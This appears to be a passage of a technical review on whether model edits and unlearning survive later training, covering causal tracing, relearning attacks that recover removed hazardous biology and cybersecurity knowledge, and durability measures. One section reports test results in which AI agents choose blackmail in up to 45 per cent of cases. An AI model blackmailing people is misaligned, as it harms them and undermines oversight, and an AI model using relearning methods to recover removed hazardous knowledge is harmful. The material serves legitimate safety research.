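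Even knowing the exact location may not be enough to make an edit last if the same weights also serve other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models on the same data with the same three unlearning algorithms. Models that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate had a better tradeoff between forgetting it and retaining the rest. This result concerns side effects rather than later training, but a developer who has to weaken an edit to limit its side effects may also make it easier to reverse.

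### What a successful edit shows about its location

The case for the second view begins with Hase and colleagues, who asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether causal tracing can tell a researcher which layer to edit for a particular fact. Instead of averaging over many facts, as Meng and colleagues had done, they took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

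rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises P from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875.

At layer 6, where ROME edits this model by default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing located many facts well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but editing the usual layers changed those facts too. Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, models and measures.

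They also redesigned the edit to resemble causal tracing. In the closest version, they added noise to the subject's name, as tracing does, and edited the model to give the true answer anyway. The tracing results then predicted the edit's success to some extent, but a researcher would still have done better to ignore them and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

The correlation may be weak partly because the scores varied so little. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so failures at the last layer probably account for most of the variance that the choice of layer explains. When nearly every edit succeeds, the immediate score cannot show that one location is better than another, even if a difference would appear after more training.

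Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a weak editing method can make a location look special. They wanted Alpaca-7B to answer questions more truthfully. They used probes to find the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated truthful from untruthful answers, and compared these with 16 random sets of 16 heads. They first steered the model by adding the average difference between truthful and untruthful activations. Steering the located heads worked far better than steering the random ones, which often had no noticeable effect.

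Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each location. They fine-tuned the model to favour truthful answers over untruthful ones, using a rank-one LoRA update that could write to the hidden state only through the chosen heads. The located heads now did about as well as fine-tuning through all the heads, but so did many of the random sets. When they edited one head at a time, 5 of 24 randomly picked heads matched fine-tuning through all the heads, and none of the 5 had a high probe accuracy.

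This is possible because each head adds a vector to the hidden state and later layers receive only the total. Suppose heads A and B contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1), for a total of (1, 1), and a truthful answer needs a total of (1, 3). Adding (0, 2) to either head's contribution produces that total, so we can't tell from the model's answer which head originally handled truthfulness. The edits were also less local than they sound. Only the chosen heads could add the change, but its strength depended on the output of every head in the same layer.

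Training randomly chosen components can also improve a skill as much as training a circuit. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) found this for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 examples for three epochs, training either the 30 per cent of components that a method ranked highest, a random 30 per cent, or all of them. Accuracy before training was 41.3 per cent.

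| Ranking method | Highest-ranked 30% | Random 30% | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| EAP | 65.3 | 65.7 | 68.3 |
| Taylor | 69.0 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

The first three methods search for circuits, while Taylor is an older score for deciding which weights to prune. IBCircuit's lead of 3 points is the largest in the table, but with 300 test questions the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 2.7 points. Over 16 combinations of ranking method and model, the average difference between the ranked and the random choice was −0.1 points. Both choices did less damage than full fine-tuning to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Seth and colleagues conclude that freezing any 70 per cent of the model provides this protection. They ran each comparison with one random seed and did not train the models again afterwards.

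The choice of components mattered far more for deletion than for training. With 30 per cent of the attention heads and MLP blocks removed, the model kept 98.6 per cent of its BoolQ accuracy when IBCircuit was used to select them, and 51.9 per cent when they were selected at random. EAP-IG, another circuit method, did little better than random at 57.1 per cent. Fine-tuning can adapt whatever weights are free to change, whereas deletion gives the model no chance to compensate.

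*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* gives a more general reason for doubt. Many different sets of weights can produce the same edited answer, and a score on that answer can't show which set an editing method has found. Technical details such as the learning rate may also matter more than the theory behind the location. Lowering one learning rate in MEMIT from 0.5 to 0.01 gave better results than MEMIT-LTI, which adds three groups of constraints to MEMIT based on how models recall facts. A difference in results between two locations can therefore come from settings that happen to suit one of them.

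### Whether the two answers conflict

The results of Guo and colleagues fit both views. On the original prompt, their factual edits worked about equally well wherever they made them, as the second view predicts. Location made a difference when they tested the edits with multiple-choice questions and relearning. Hase and colleagues tested reworded prompts, but neither they nor Wang and Veitch retrained an edited model, so their results don't show whether location affects durability.

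An edit's location could still affect how well it survives further training, even if it doesn't affect the score right after the edit. In the example with two heads, adding (0, 2) through A or B gives the same answer at first, but either addition only outweighs the old answer. Further training could probably bring that answer back more easily than if the edit had removed the old contribution at its source.

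Both sides also agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Hase and colleagues found that it didn't predict which edits would succeed, and Guo and colleagues found that edits based on output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model and sometimes did worse. The remaining dispute is whether a more careful analysis of the mechanism would do better.

A simple rule of editing early-to-middle MLP layers might work as well as using interpretability to choose the location. Hase and colleagues' results favour those layers regardless of the tracing results, and Guo and colleagues' lookup layers for sports were also early MLP blocks. Guo and colleagues compared them with random MLP blocks that weren't limited to the early layers, so we can't tell whether other early blocks would have worked equally well. Location might therefore matter for durability, because late edits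 are easier to undo, even if the probes and path patching added nothing to the simple rule.

Guo and colleagues report their largest differences on changed prompts, which don't test whether an edit survives later training. On relearning, their random edits were competitive. Boglioni and colleagues have stronger evidence from later training, but only for a location they built into the model. They also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues as evidence that when unlearning succeeds, targeting the located parameters isn't the reason. For now, I put more weight on the claim that some locations are bad for durability than on the claim that interpretability can find especially good ones.

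### An experiment that could decide it

The quickest useful experiment would start from the public LACUNA models. The six groups use 30 per cent of the eligible weights, and the other 70 per cent belong to no group. From that 70 per cent, a researcher could randomly choose enough weights to make up 15 per cent of all eligible weights, then train them with the oracle's objective until the model had forgotten as much as the oracle's model. The researcher would then fine-tune both models in the same way and try 200 times to extract each address from each model. If both leaked equally often, the oracle's durability would come from training few weights. If the model edited at random locations leaked more, the location would matter.

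With 100 people, leak rates of 20 and 40 per cent would differ by about three standard errors, but rates of 10 and 15 per cent would differ by only about one. The researcher would therefore need more people or several repetitions to find a small effect.

A second experiment would have to use facts that the model learned in ordinary training, because those are the facts that researchers need interpretability to locate. The researcher could make the same edits in four places: the lookup layers, other early MLP blocks of the same size, the components that causal tracing selects, and random components of the same size and type. Each location would need its own learning rate. The edits would also have to start with similar scores on ordinary and multiple-choice prompts, because an edit that starts weaker may be lost sooner for that reason alone.

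The researcher would then train copies of every model further with the same procedure, some on unrelated data and others on half of the original facts. If the lookup edits outlasted those in other early blocks, the location found by interpretability would have improved durability. If these two kinds of edit lasted equally long but both outlasted the edits guided by causal tracing, choosing an early block would be enough. If all four kinds lasted equally long, location would make no difference to durability, even if it affected the answers to changed prompts.

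If the researcher matches the edits on their first scores, an edit in a poor location may need larger weight changes to reach the same score, and larger changes might be easier or harder to undo. The researcher should therefore record the size of every edit. The experiment should also include a skill such as arithmetic, because Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the right location for a skill may change during training.

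## Which later training makes a fair test?

An edit can survive one kind of further training and fail under another, so a claim that it survives is of little use unless it specifies the training. RMU, for example, is an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations at a few layers when the model processes unwanted material. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, used RMU to make a 3-billion-weight Llama model forget 100 historical facts. The model could still answer 12 per cent of the questions, and 14 per cent after 600 steps of training on unrelated trivia. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used RMU on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, then retrained it on four-fifths of the forgotten facts. Its accuracy on the remaining fifth returned almost to the original level. RMU looks much less durable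 in this second study, although the models and facts also differed.

Researchers have developed these tests furthest for unlearning, where someone may want to recover the removed material. Most of the unlearning methods they test change weights throughout the model, so the results are more useful for choosing a test than for predicting how long localized edits last.

### From unrelated data to full post-training

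The table lists kinds of later training, roughly from the weakest push against an edit to the strongest. Post-training means the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

| Later training | Practical question |
|---|---|
| Unrelated data in another format | Will a customer who fine-tunes the model for another purpose remove the edit by accident? |
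| Unrelated content in the format of the test | Did the edit only stop the model from answering this kind of question? |
| Ordinary data with a few examples that oppose the edit | Will the edit survive a mixed dataset that nobody has checked for such examples? |
| Part of the removed material | Can somebody who has some of the material get the rest back? |
| Full post-training | Can a developer edit a model early and still find the edit in the finished assistant? |

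The order is only a rule of thumb, because the amount of training matters too. A long run on unrelated data may damage the edit more than a few steps on the removed material.

Format has its own row because an edit may only change how the model responds to a type of question. Suppose unlearning has trained a model to reply "No idea" to any question about the Salem witch trials. Later training on other questions with proper answers could weaken that habit and bring back the old answers, even if the new data never mentioned Salem.

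The trivia in Singh and colleagues' test belongs in this second row, since it was 200 questions and answers on subjects such as geography and sport. They also tried 400 questions on subjects close to the forgotten ones, such as Apollo 11 when the forgotten questions were about the Challenger disaster. The next table shows the percentage of forgotten questions that the model could answer in at least one of several wordings. The original model answered 76 per cent. JensUn, their own method, trains the model to answer "No idea".

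| Unlearning method | Straight after unlearning | After unrelated questions | After neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 200 steps | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL-Div, 200 steps | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU, 200 steps | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

GradDiff looked better than RMU immediately after unlearning, but far worse after any further training. For every method, training on neighbouring questions brought back at least as many answers as training on unrelated ones. The choice of questions also changed how the methods compared, as RMU was 11 points worse than the shorter JensUn run after training on unrelated questions but only 1 point worse after training on neighbouring ones.

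These figures are closer to a worst case than to what a customer would cause by accident. Singh and colleagues chose the training settings to bring back as much as possible and ignored whether the model remained useful. With 16 examples per step, 600 steps amount to 48 passes through the 200 unrelated questions, far more than in ordinary fine-tuning.

A few opposing examples may be enough to undo an edit. Glass and colleagues suspected this of the refusals that made up 0.1 per cent of their data. To find out, a researcher could keep the dataset the same size and vary the share of opposing examples, using shares of 0, 0.1 and 1 per cent, say. For a factual edit, an opposing example would state the fact as it was before the edit. The researcher would have to test edited facts that the data leaves out, because the training would directly teach the model the old versions of any it included.

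### Telling recovered knowledge from new knowledge

If the later training includes removed material, a model that answers correctly may have held the answer all along or may have just learned it. Deeb and Roger separate these two cases by randomly splitting the removed facts into two sets, T and V. They make the model unlearn both sets, retrain it only on T, and then test it on V.

The split works only if the facts in V can't be inferred from those in T. For example, a model can't work out from the dates of other events whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the model gets the facts in V right again, it must have retrieved them from its own weights.

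Training on T can bring V back if unlearning hid all the facts in the same way, as with the shared weight in the earlier toy example about athletes.

In most of their experiments, Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. They tried several learning rates and kept the one that recovered the most, so their results describe a determined attacker. They report

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

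If the unlearned model scores 0.70 after retraining and the original model scores 0.80 after the same retraining, the recovery rate is 0.70 / 0.80, or 0.875. Retraining the original model as well accounts for gains unrelated to unlearning, such as practice with the question format. However, a model that only guessed on four-option questions would still have a recovery rate of 0.25 / 0.80, or 0.31. Subtracting 0.25 from both accuracies would correct for this and lower the rate in the first example to 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82.

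For every method they tested, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent when the model had learned the facts in pretraining and lost little of its other knowledge during unlearning, which is too high to be explained by guessing. Their results also suggest that unlearning looks more robust when researchers first teach the model the facts by fine-tuning, so an experiment on invented facts may overstate durability.

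Retraining can reveal knowledge that a change of prompt doesn't. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a test of a 6-billion-weight model after unlearning. The model scored 0.03 when the researchers reworded the questions or added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. Retraining raised the score to 78.21, less than a point below the original model's. A rise like that could also come from fast relearning, so the held-out facts are needed to tell the two apart.

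A relearning text can also omit the answer. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), researchers made a model forget the Harry Potter books, then trained it on passages about the other characters that never mentioned Hermione Granger. The model began to produce her name again. Such attacks succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time when the unlearning had been shallow.

Singh and colleagues held out whole topics. After unlearning with JensUn, they retrained the model on the 40 questions about two of their five topics and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 of the 60 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 (15 per cent) after 1,000. The answers are names, dates and places that a model could hardly guess, so some knowledge had probably returned, but the score was still far below the original model's 76 per cent on the full set. In a smaller test, they retrained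 the model on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 questions about the Salem witch trials, and it never answered more than one of the remaining questions correctly.

This is a good result for JensUn, but it doesn't prove that the missing facts are gone. Holding out whole topics avoids teaching the answers, since training on the Cod Wars can't teach a model about Krakatoa. But it may be worse at finding hidden knowledge if unlearning hid each topic separately. Deeb and Roger did recover knowledge across broad categories of exam questions, so recovery can transfer between topics. Singh and colleagues report the topic test only for JensUn, so it is unclear how much better JensUn does than other methods when the later training includes removed material.

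### The same budget for every model

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave the same relearning test to 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They used the test to check TRIAGE, which is mainly a way to measure how unlearning changes a model internally. They trained each version on 50 documents from the material to be forgotten, with five passes and four documents per step, for a total of about 65 steps against a limit of 500. They then measured how much accuracy returned on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

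They kept the budget small so that the result would reflect how easily the knowledge came back. A stronger attack would recover more from every version, so they claim only to rank the versions at this budget. That ranking might not hold at another budget, since the gap Singh and colleagues found between RMU and JensUn nearly vanished when they changed the data.

| Unlearned versions | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
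|---|---|
| Hardly changed by unlearning (3 methods) | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed mainly on the target and related material (5 methods) | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Damaged throughout (3 methods) | 0 to 1.2 |

The first and last rows both have low figures, but for different reasons. The versions in the first row had forgotten almost nothing, so they had almost nothing to regain. Those in the last row had largely stopped working, and 65 training steps didn't repair them. A low figure is therefore evidence of durability only if the model has forgotten the target material and can still do other things.

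The middle row has a similar problem, because a model can't regain more than it lost. The DPO method had lowered accuracy on the target questions by only 9 per cent of its original value, compared with 48 per cent for RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving the model after every epoch of unlearning and retraining each saved copy. It then takes copies from different methods that had nearly the same accuracy before retraining and compares their accuracy on held-out facts afterwards. The gain alone can mislead, because a model that rises from 10 to 40 per cent regains twice as many points as one that rises from 30 to 45, but still answers fewer questions correctly.

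Some answers might also have come from the 50 documents. The first three versions gained almost nothing from them, so this training doesn't raise scores in general. But those versions may already have contained the documents' information, whereas a model that had really lost it could have relearned it.

### Further edits

Later edits are also a form of later training, and they matter to a developer who wants to keep correcting the same model. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, used ROME to write facts one after another into GPT-2 XL. By the 25th edit, retention of the edits and locality (the share of unrelated answers that stay the same) had both fallen to zero. ROME also collapsed on GPT-J, while MEMIT kept both scores at 1.0. Since locality collapsed as well, ROME seems to have erased the earlier edits by damaging the model as a whole.

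The GPT-2 XL result is the weaker evidence of the two. In Singh's tests of single edits on CounterFact, ROME succeeded only 20 per cent of the time on that model, with a locality of zero. Meng and colleagues reported an efficacy of 100 per cent for the same method and model, so Singh's set-up may be at fault. On GPT-J, single ROME edits succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time, so the collapse there is better evidence that the repetition caused the damage. Singh doesn't give the number of edits that MEMIT survived. MEMIT also fails eventually, as it did in Yang, Sun and colleagues' run of 1,000 edits.

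One possible cause is that the edited matrices grow. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the ROME example, the original matrix has a norm of √2, or 1.41, and the edited one has a norm of √5, or 2.24. For any update Δ,

‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖Δ‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩

where ⟨W, Δ⟩ is the same kind of product as in the reversal fraction. In the example this gives 2 + 5 − 2 = 5. The norm shrinks only if the update points strongly enough against the existing weights. If the two are unrelated, the last term is close to zero and every edit makes the matrix larger.

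*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Gupta, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured matrix norms over 2,000 successive edits with ROME, MEMIT and two other methods on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The norms of the edited matrices kept rising while those of the other layers stayed constant, and the models got worse at general language tasks. After 2,000 ROME edits at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, the activations at layer 40 were little more than half their original length.

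Matrix norms also rose when developers did ordinary fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight Llama model, but they rose together across all the matrices. Gupta and colleagues therefore blame the imbalance between edited and unedited layers. Their evidence is that the imbalance and the damage increased together, which doesn't show that one caused the other. They point to a later method, ENCORE, that restrains the growth and allows longer sequences of edits. Growth alone isn't enough to predict when an edit will fail, since MEMIT's matrices grew as well.

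Fine-tuning spreads its changes over many matrices, while further edits keep changing the same few. Showing that an edit survives one therefore doesn't show that it would survive the other.

### Beliefs installed before post-training

Full post-training is expensive, so few researchers test whether an earlier change survives it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, provide some evidence, although they studied changes to the whole model rather than localized edits. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on invented documents meant to give it a concern for animal welfare, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. The finished model gave a probability of about 95 per cent that the invented companies and people in the documents were real, compared with 53 per cent for a control model trained without the documents. It scored 46 out of 100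 on the intended behaviour, compared with 29 for the control.

The belief was therefore still strong after post-training, and the behaviour was present but weaker. Both figures come from finished models, so they don't show how much post-training removed. Production post-training is also much longer.

A second case has before-and-after figures. Cho and colleagues had trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about the values an AI system should have. Nutter and colleagues tested the released versions in a scenario where an AI agent can use blackmail.

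| Stage | Blackmail rate with the documents (%) | Control (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31.5 | 37 | 5.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.5 | 45 | 12.5 |

Post-training raised the blackmail rate from 0 to 32.5 per cent, but it also raised the control model's rate, and the final difference between the models is still about two-thirds of the first. With 400 samples per model, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors after supervised fine-tuning, but about 3.7 after reinforcement learning. The comparison with the first row is rough because that row's figures come from Cho and colleagues' own tests.

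The paper's main proposal, grafting, trains an update on the base model and adds it to the weights of a model that has already been through post-training. The grafted Nemotron models blackmailed in 1.2 per cent of cases or fewer, which shows that a developer can avoid the effects of post-training by making the change afterwards. But Nutter and colleagues didn't train the grafted models any further, so their results don't show whether a grafted belief would survive more training.

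### Whether enough training can undo anything

With enough examples a model can learn almost any fact, so further training can eventually undo almost any edit, and a verdict of "durable" or "not durable" depends on how long the tester kept going. A curve that shows retention at several points over a stated range is less arbitrary. If one edit keeps 95 per cent of its effect after 100 steps and 20 per cent after 2,000, while another keeps 70 and 60 per cent, the first is better for a customer who will fine-tune briefly and the second for one who will train for longer.

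The objection also depends on what the training data contain. If the held-out facts are independent of the training data, training on that data can't teach them. A model can relearn facts that are in the data, but the speed of relearning is then hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that there is no reliable baseline for the number of training steps, since nobody knows how many would show that the knowledge had only been hidden. A similar model that never knew the facts would provide a baseline, but researchers seldom have such a model.

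More training is not always a harder test, which is another reason to plot a curve. In one experiment in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, the attack became less successful beyond 40 steps, regardless of how deep the unlearning had been. A tester who measured only at the end of a longer run could have missed knowledge that had returned earlier.

The number of steps alone is a poor measure of later training. The relearning test in TRIAGE trains the model on 250 documents, counting repeats, whereas 600 steps in Singh and colleagues' test train it on 9,600 questions and answers. Readers can compare two curves only if each is reported with its data, batch size, learning rate and set of trainable weights.

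Where the curve ends should depend on the intended use. A customer adapting a model would normally stop training when the model no longer improves on new examples of the customer's task, so a test of accidental loss can use the same rule. That rule should apply to every edit being compared. For deliberate recovery, the limit could be the data and computing time that a plausible attacker has. The score should be the most the attacker recovers at any point while the model still works. For repeated editing, the limit could be the number of corrections a developer expects to make before replacing the model.

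The tester should set the stopping rule before seeing any scores, then continue training somewhat past the stopping point to see whether retention drops soon afterward. In Singh and colleagues' topic test, stopping at 200 steps would have shown only a third of the answers that had returned by step 1,000.

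## Controls and measures for a durability experiment

An edited model's score may fall after further training because the edit weakened, because the training damaged the whole model, or because it changed the way the model answers questions. A steady score can also mislead if the training itself taught the model the new answers. To separate these effects, a researcher needs five versions of the model, tested on the same items at the same points in training.

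### Fixing the claim first

The researcher should start by writing down a claim that the results could contradict, such as "1,000 factual edits in the located components of this model will keep at least half of their effect through 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on this dataset, and will keep more of it than the same edits in random components." The researcher should also fix the learning rate, batch size, checkpoints, number of repeats and rule for success before anyone sees a score. Someone who tries four kinds of fine-tuning, three measures of success and five checkpoints has 60 results to choose from, and about three of them would pass a 5 per cent significance test even if there were no real effect.

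The rule for counting an edit as successful can greatly change the measured result. Cheng and colleagues made 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J and then fine-tuned the model with LoRA. Success fell by 30 points on zsRE, where the new answer must be the model's top choice, but by only 5 on CounterFact, where it only has to be more probable than the old answer. They think the rules explain the difference, but the two datasets also contain different facts. Scoring the same facts under both rules would show how much of the difference comes from the rules.

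Testing only the prompt used for the edit isn't enough, because an edit can last in that wording and still fail when the question is reworded. *ForgetBench* used AlphaEdit to write 500 invented facts one after another into a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. On average, the model still answered 97.9 per cent of the earlier questions correctly in their original wording, but its accuracy was 93 percentage points lower when the questions were reworded.

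At every checkpoint, the researcher should test the model on the original prompts, rewordings, neighbouring facts, and some unedited facts it already knew, and should also measure its general ability. Saving the weights also helps, because the researcher can later measure reversal or changes in the circuit.

### The five arms

Each version of the model is one arm of the experiment.

| Arm | False conclusion it prevents |
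|---|---|
| Untouched model | The edit produced every success, including those the model had before |
| Edit only | A low score after training means that the edit faded, when it may never have worked |
| Train only | The edit produced every success after training, including those that training alone would produce |
| Edit, then train | A good immediate score means that the edit will last |
| Random-location edit, then train | The edit lasted because localization found the right place |

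Cheng and colleagues built the first four arms, and their results show why the unedited ones matter. Before any edit, Llama2 passed the CounterFact test for 20 per cent of the facts in one set of 100. In GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from 100 per cent to 21.9 per cent. Meng and colleagues found that an unedited GPT-2 XL passes the test for 22.2 per cent of CounterFact records, so probably none of the edits' effect survived. Without that baseline, about a fifth of the effect would seem to have survived.

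The untouched model can't replace the train-only arm, however. After full fine-tuning of Llama2, AlphaEdit's success on CounterFact was between 48 and 49 per cent, whether Cheng and colleagues had made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits. The untouched model scored 20 per cent, but the difference doesn't show that the edits survived, because a model that had lost both the old and the new answers would give the new one the higher probability about half the time. If an unedited copy also scored 48 per cent after the same fine-tuning, the edit would have no measurable effect left. Cheng and colleagues did fine-tune unedited copies, but they used them to check the fine-tuning and calculated the decay from the edited models alone.

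All the trained arms need the same data in the same order, the same settings, and the same number of steps. The random-location edit should use the same number and types of components as the located edit, as in Chen and colleagues' control, but it needs its own learning rate. The researcher also has to score the random-location edit before the later training. Otherwise, a low final score could mean either that the edit faded or that it never worked.

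### An invented example with 1,000 facts

Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 new facts into a model and gets the hypothetical results below. Each figure is the percentage of those facts for which the model gives the new answer.

| Model | Before later training (%) | After later training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5 | 15 |
| Edited in the located components | 90 | 55 |
| Edited in random components | 88 | 50 |

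The simplest measure of retention divides the edited model's later score by its first score, which gives 55 / 90, or 61 per cent. But training alone raised the unedited model to 15 per cent, so the edit can't take credit for all of the 55. Corrected retention compares the edited and unedited models at the same point in training:

Effect(t) = success of the edited model at t − success of the unedited model at t

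Retention(t) = Effect(t) / Effect(0)

Here t is the number of later training steps. The immediate effect is 90 − 5 = 85 points, and the effect after training is 55 − 15 = 40 points, so corrected retention is 40 / 85, or 47 per cent. Subtracting the untouched model's 5 per cent from both edited scores would give 50 / 85, or 59 per cent, which wrongly includes the 10 points that came from training. In practice, the correction lowered the retention of Glass and colleagues' brevity edit in Llama-3.1-8B under reinforcement learning from 109 to 64 per cent.

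Corrected retention measures how much difference the edit still makes, so it can be low even when the edited weights still work perfectly. If the later training also taught the new facts, the unedited model might score 90 per cent and the edited one 92. Retention would then be 2 / 85, or about 2 per cent. The researcher should therefore report all the scores along with the ratio, and search the training data for the edited facts.

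The averages also don't show how many individual edits changed. Suppose 400 of the 900 initial successes fail after training, while 50 of the 100 initial failures become successes. The edit flip ratio, the share of initially successful edits that later fail, is 400 / 900, or 44 per cent. The average falls by only 35 points because the 50 new successes offset some of the losses.

The flip ratio can be checked against the average success rate, which can't fall by more than the flips alone would lower it. For the MEMIT edits in GPT-J on zsRE, Cheng and colleagues report a flip ratio of 15.6 per cent after LoRA fine-tuning. With an initial success rate of 96.6 per cent, those flips could lower the average by at most 15 points, but it fell by 30. The flip ratio and the average are probably based on different definitions of success.

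### How much credit the location earns

In the invented example, the random-location edit has an immediate effect of 88 − 5 = 83 points and a later effect of 50 − 15 = 35 points. Its retention is 42 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the located edit. The located edit has a later effect of 40 points, but the random arm shows that an edit in an arbitrary place would have kept 35 of them, so the location accounts for 5 points. The located edit was already 2 points ahead before the later training, so its lead grew by only 3 points.

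*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses a similar control, but with directions in activation space instead of components. The paper argues that relearning easily reverses changes along the directions in which a model's activations vary most. Its method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes those directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning objective, so that training mostly changes other directions. The control removes the same number of random directions instead.

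After unlearning, each model was put through Deeb and Roger's relearning test. On cybersecurity, accuracy on the held-out questions was 31.6 per cent with MCU and 37.6 per cent with the random directions removed. On biology, the figures were 26.4 and 29.7 per cent. This is some evidence that the choice of directions matters, but the cybersecurity models had different accuracies before retraining, 25.9 per cent with MCU and 19.9 per cent with the random directions removed. MCU's advantage on cybersecurity is therefore 6 points if we compare final scores, but 12 points if we compare how much each score rose.

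### Comparing edits that start out equal

Matching the models on their first score removes this ambiguity. The same researchers did this for an existing unlearning method with and without MCU, using model copies saved during unlearning.

| Questions | Method | Unlearning steps | Accuracy before retraining (%) | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Without MCU | 96 | 23.6 | 38.9 |
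| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 208 | 23.9 | 32.6 |
| Biology | Without MCU | 154 | 23.2 | 29.6 |
| Biology | With MCU | 231 | 22.8 | 25.4 |

In the main results, where the copies weren't matched on starting accuracy, accuracy on cybersecurity rose by 17.0 points without MCU and by 5.7 with it. In the matched copies, it rose by 15.3 and 8.7 points, so MCU's apparent advantage fell from about 11 points to about 7. Final accuracy was 5.6 points lower with MCU in the main results and 6.3 points lower in the matched copies. The unequal start therefore affected the comparison of final scores less than the comparison of rises.

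The match is weaker than it looks because every copy already scored at about chance on the four-option questions. Further unlearning can't lower such a score much, but it may still change the weights. The MCU copy for cybersecurity had more than twice as many unlearning steps as the copy without MCU, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training. The held-out sets were also small, with roughly 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions.

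Two editing methods can both succeed nearly every time, so their success rates may not distinguish them. The probability a model gives the edited answer may also be a poor guide to how long the edit will last. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), a model gave the edited answer "Apple" a probability of 0.992, but after one and a half epochs of fine-tuning, that answer was no longer among its three most probable words. Facts from pretraining held up better, although they started at around 60 per cent. Researchers should therefore match edits on how well they work with reworded prompts and on their side effects, as well as on success.

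Another way to match edits is to compare them only on the facts where both worked at first. In the invented example, that would leave between 780 and 880 of the 1,000 facts. This comparison would exclude the facts that were hardest for either edit, so it should appear beside the full result.

### Durability curves and half-lives

A durability curve plots corrected retention against the amount of later training. The researcher needs most of the checkpoints early, because models often forget fastest at the start. *FOREVER* (2026) measured this in a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model that learned a series of tasks. The error on earlier tasks rose about seven times faster at the beginning of training on a new task than later.

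A simple way to space the tests is to double the total number of training steps each time. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a relearning test with checkpoints after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. The researchers rescale each model's recovery so that 0 is its level straight after unlearning and 1 is its level before unlearning, then average the curve over the checkpoints. This average gives the first step as much weight as the last 32, so two studies with different checkpoints could get different averages from the same curve. The researchers also test the model on all 400 forgotten examples, including the 40 they retrain it on, so a small part of the measured recovery is new learning.

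Forgetting curves for language models go back at least to *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), which found that larger models forget less. The most detailed evidence on injected facts comes from Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They invented passages about subjects such as a government of Mars, then put them into the training data while continuing to pretrain OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They used 1,800 test phrases to follow what the models retained afterwards. For each one, they calculated

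retainability = (L at t − L before injection) / (L at its peak − L before injection)

where L is the log probability of the right words and t is the number of training steps since the peak. If L rises from −10 to −6 and later falls to −8, retainability is 2 / 4, or 50 per cent.

Chang and colleagues found that average retainability fell nearly linearly with the logarithm of t, the number of training steps, so each tenfold increase in training lowered it by about the same number of points. Suppose the loss is 20 points each time, starting from 100 per cent after one step. Retention is then 80 per cent after 10 steps, 60 after 100 and 40 after 1,000. It reaches 50 per cent after about 316 steps but doesn't reach 25 per cent until about 5,600. A constant half-life of 316 steps, as in radioactive decay, would leave only 11 per cent after 1,000 steps.

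*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* suggests one reason for this shape. It estimates that T steps of relearning reverse a share 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the change along each direction, where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. Changes along high-variance directions disappear within a few steps and the others last much longer, so an edit spread over both kinds would fade quickly at first and then slowly. The derivation uses a linear approximation and assumes that the relearning data resemble the forgotten material, so it may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning.

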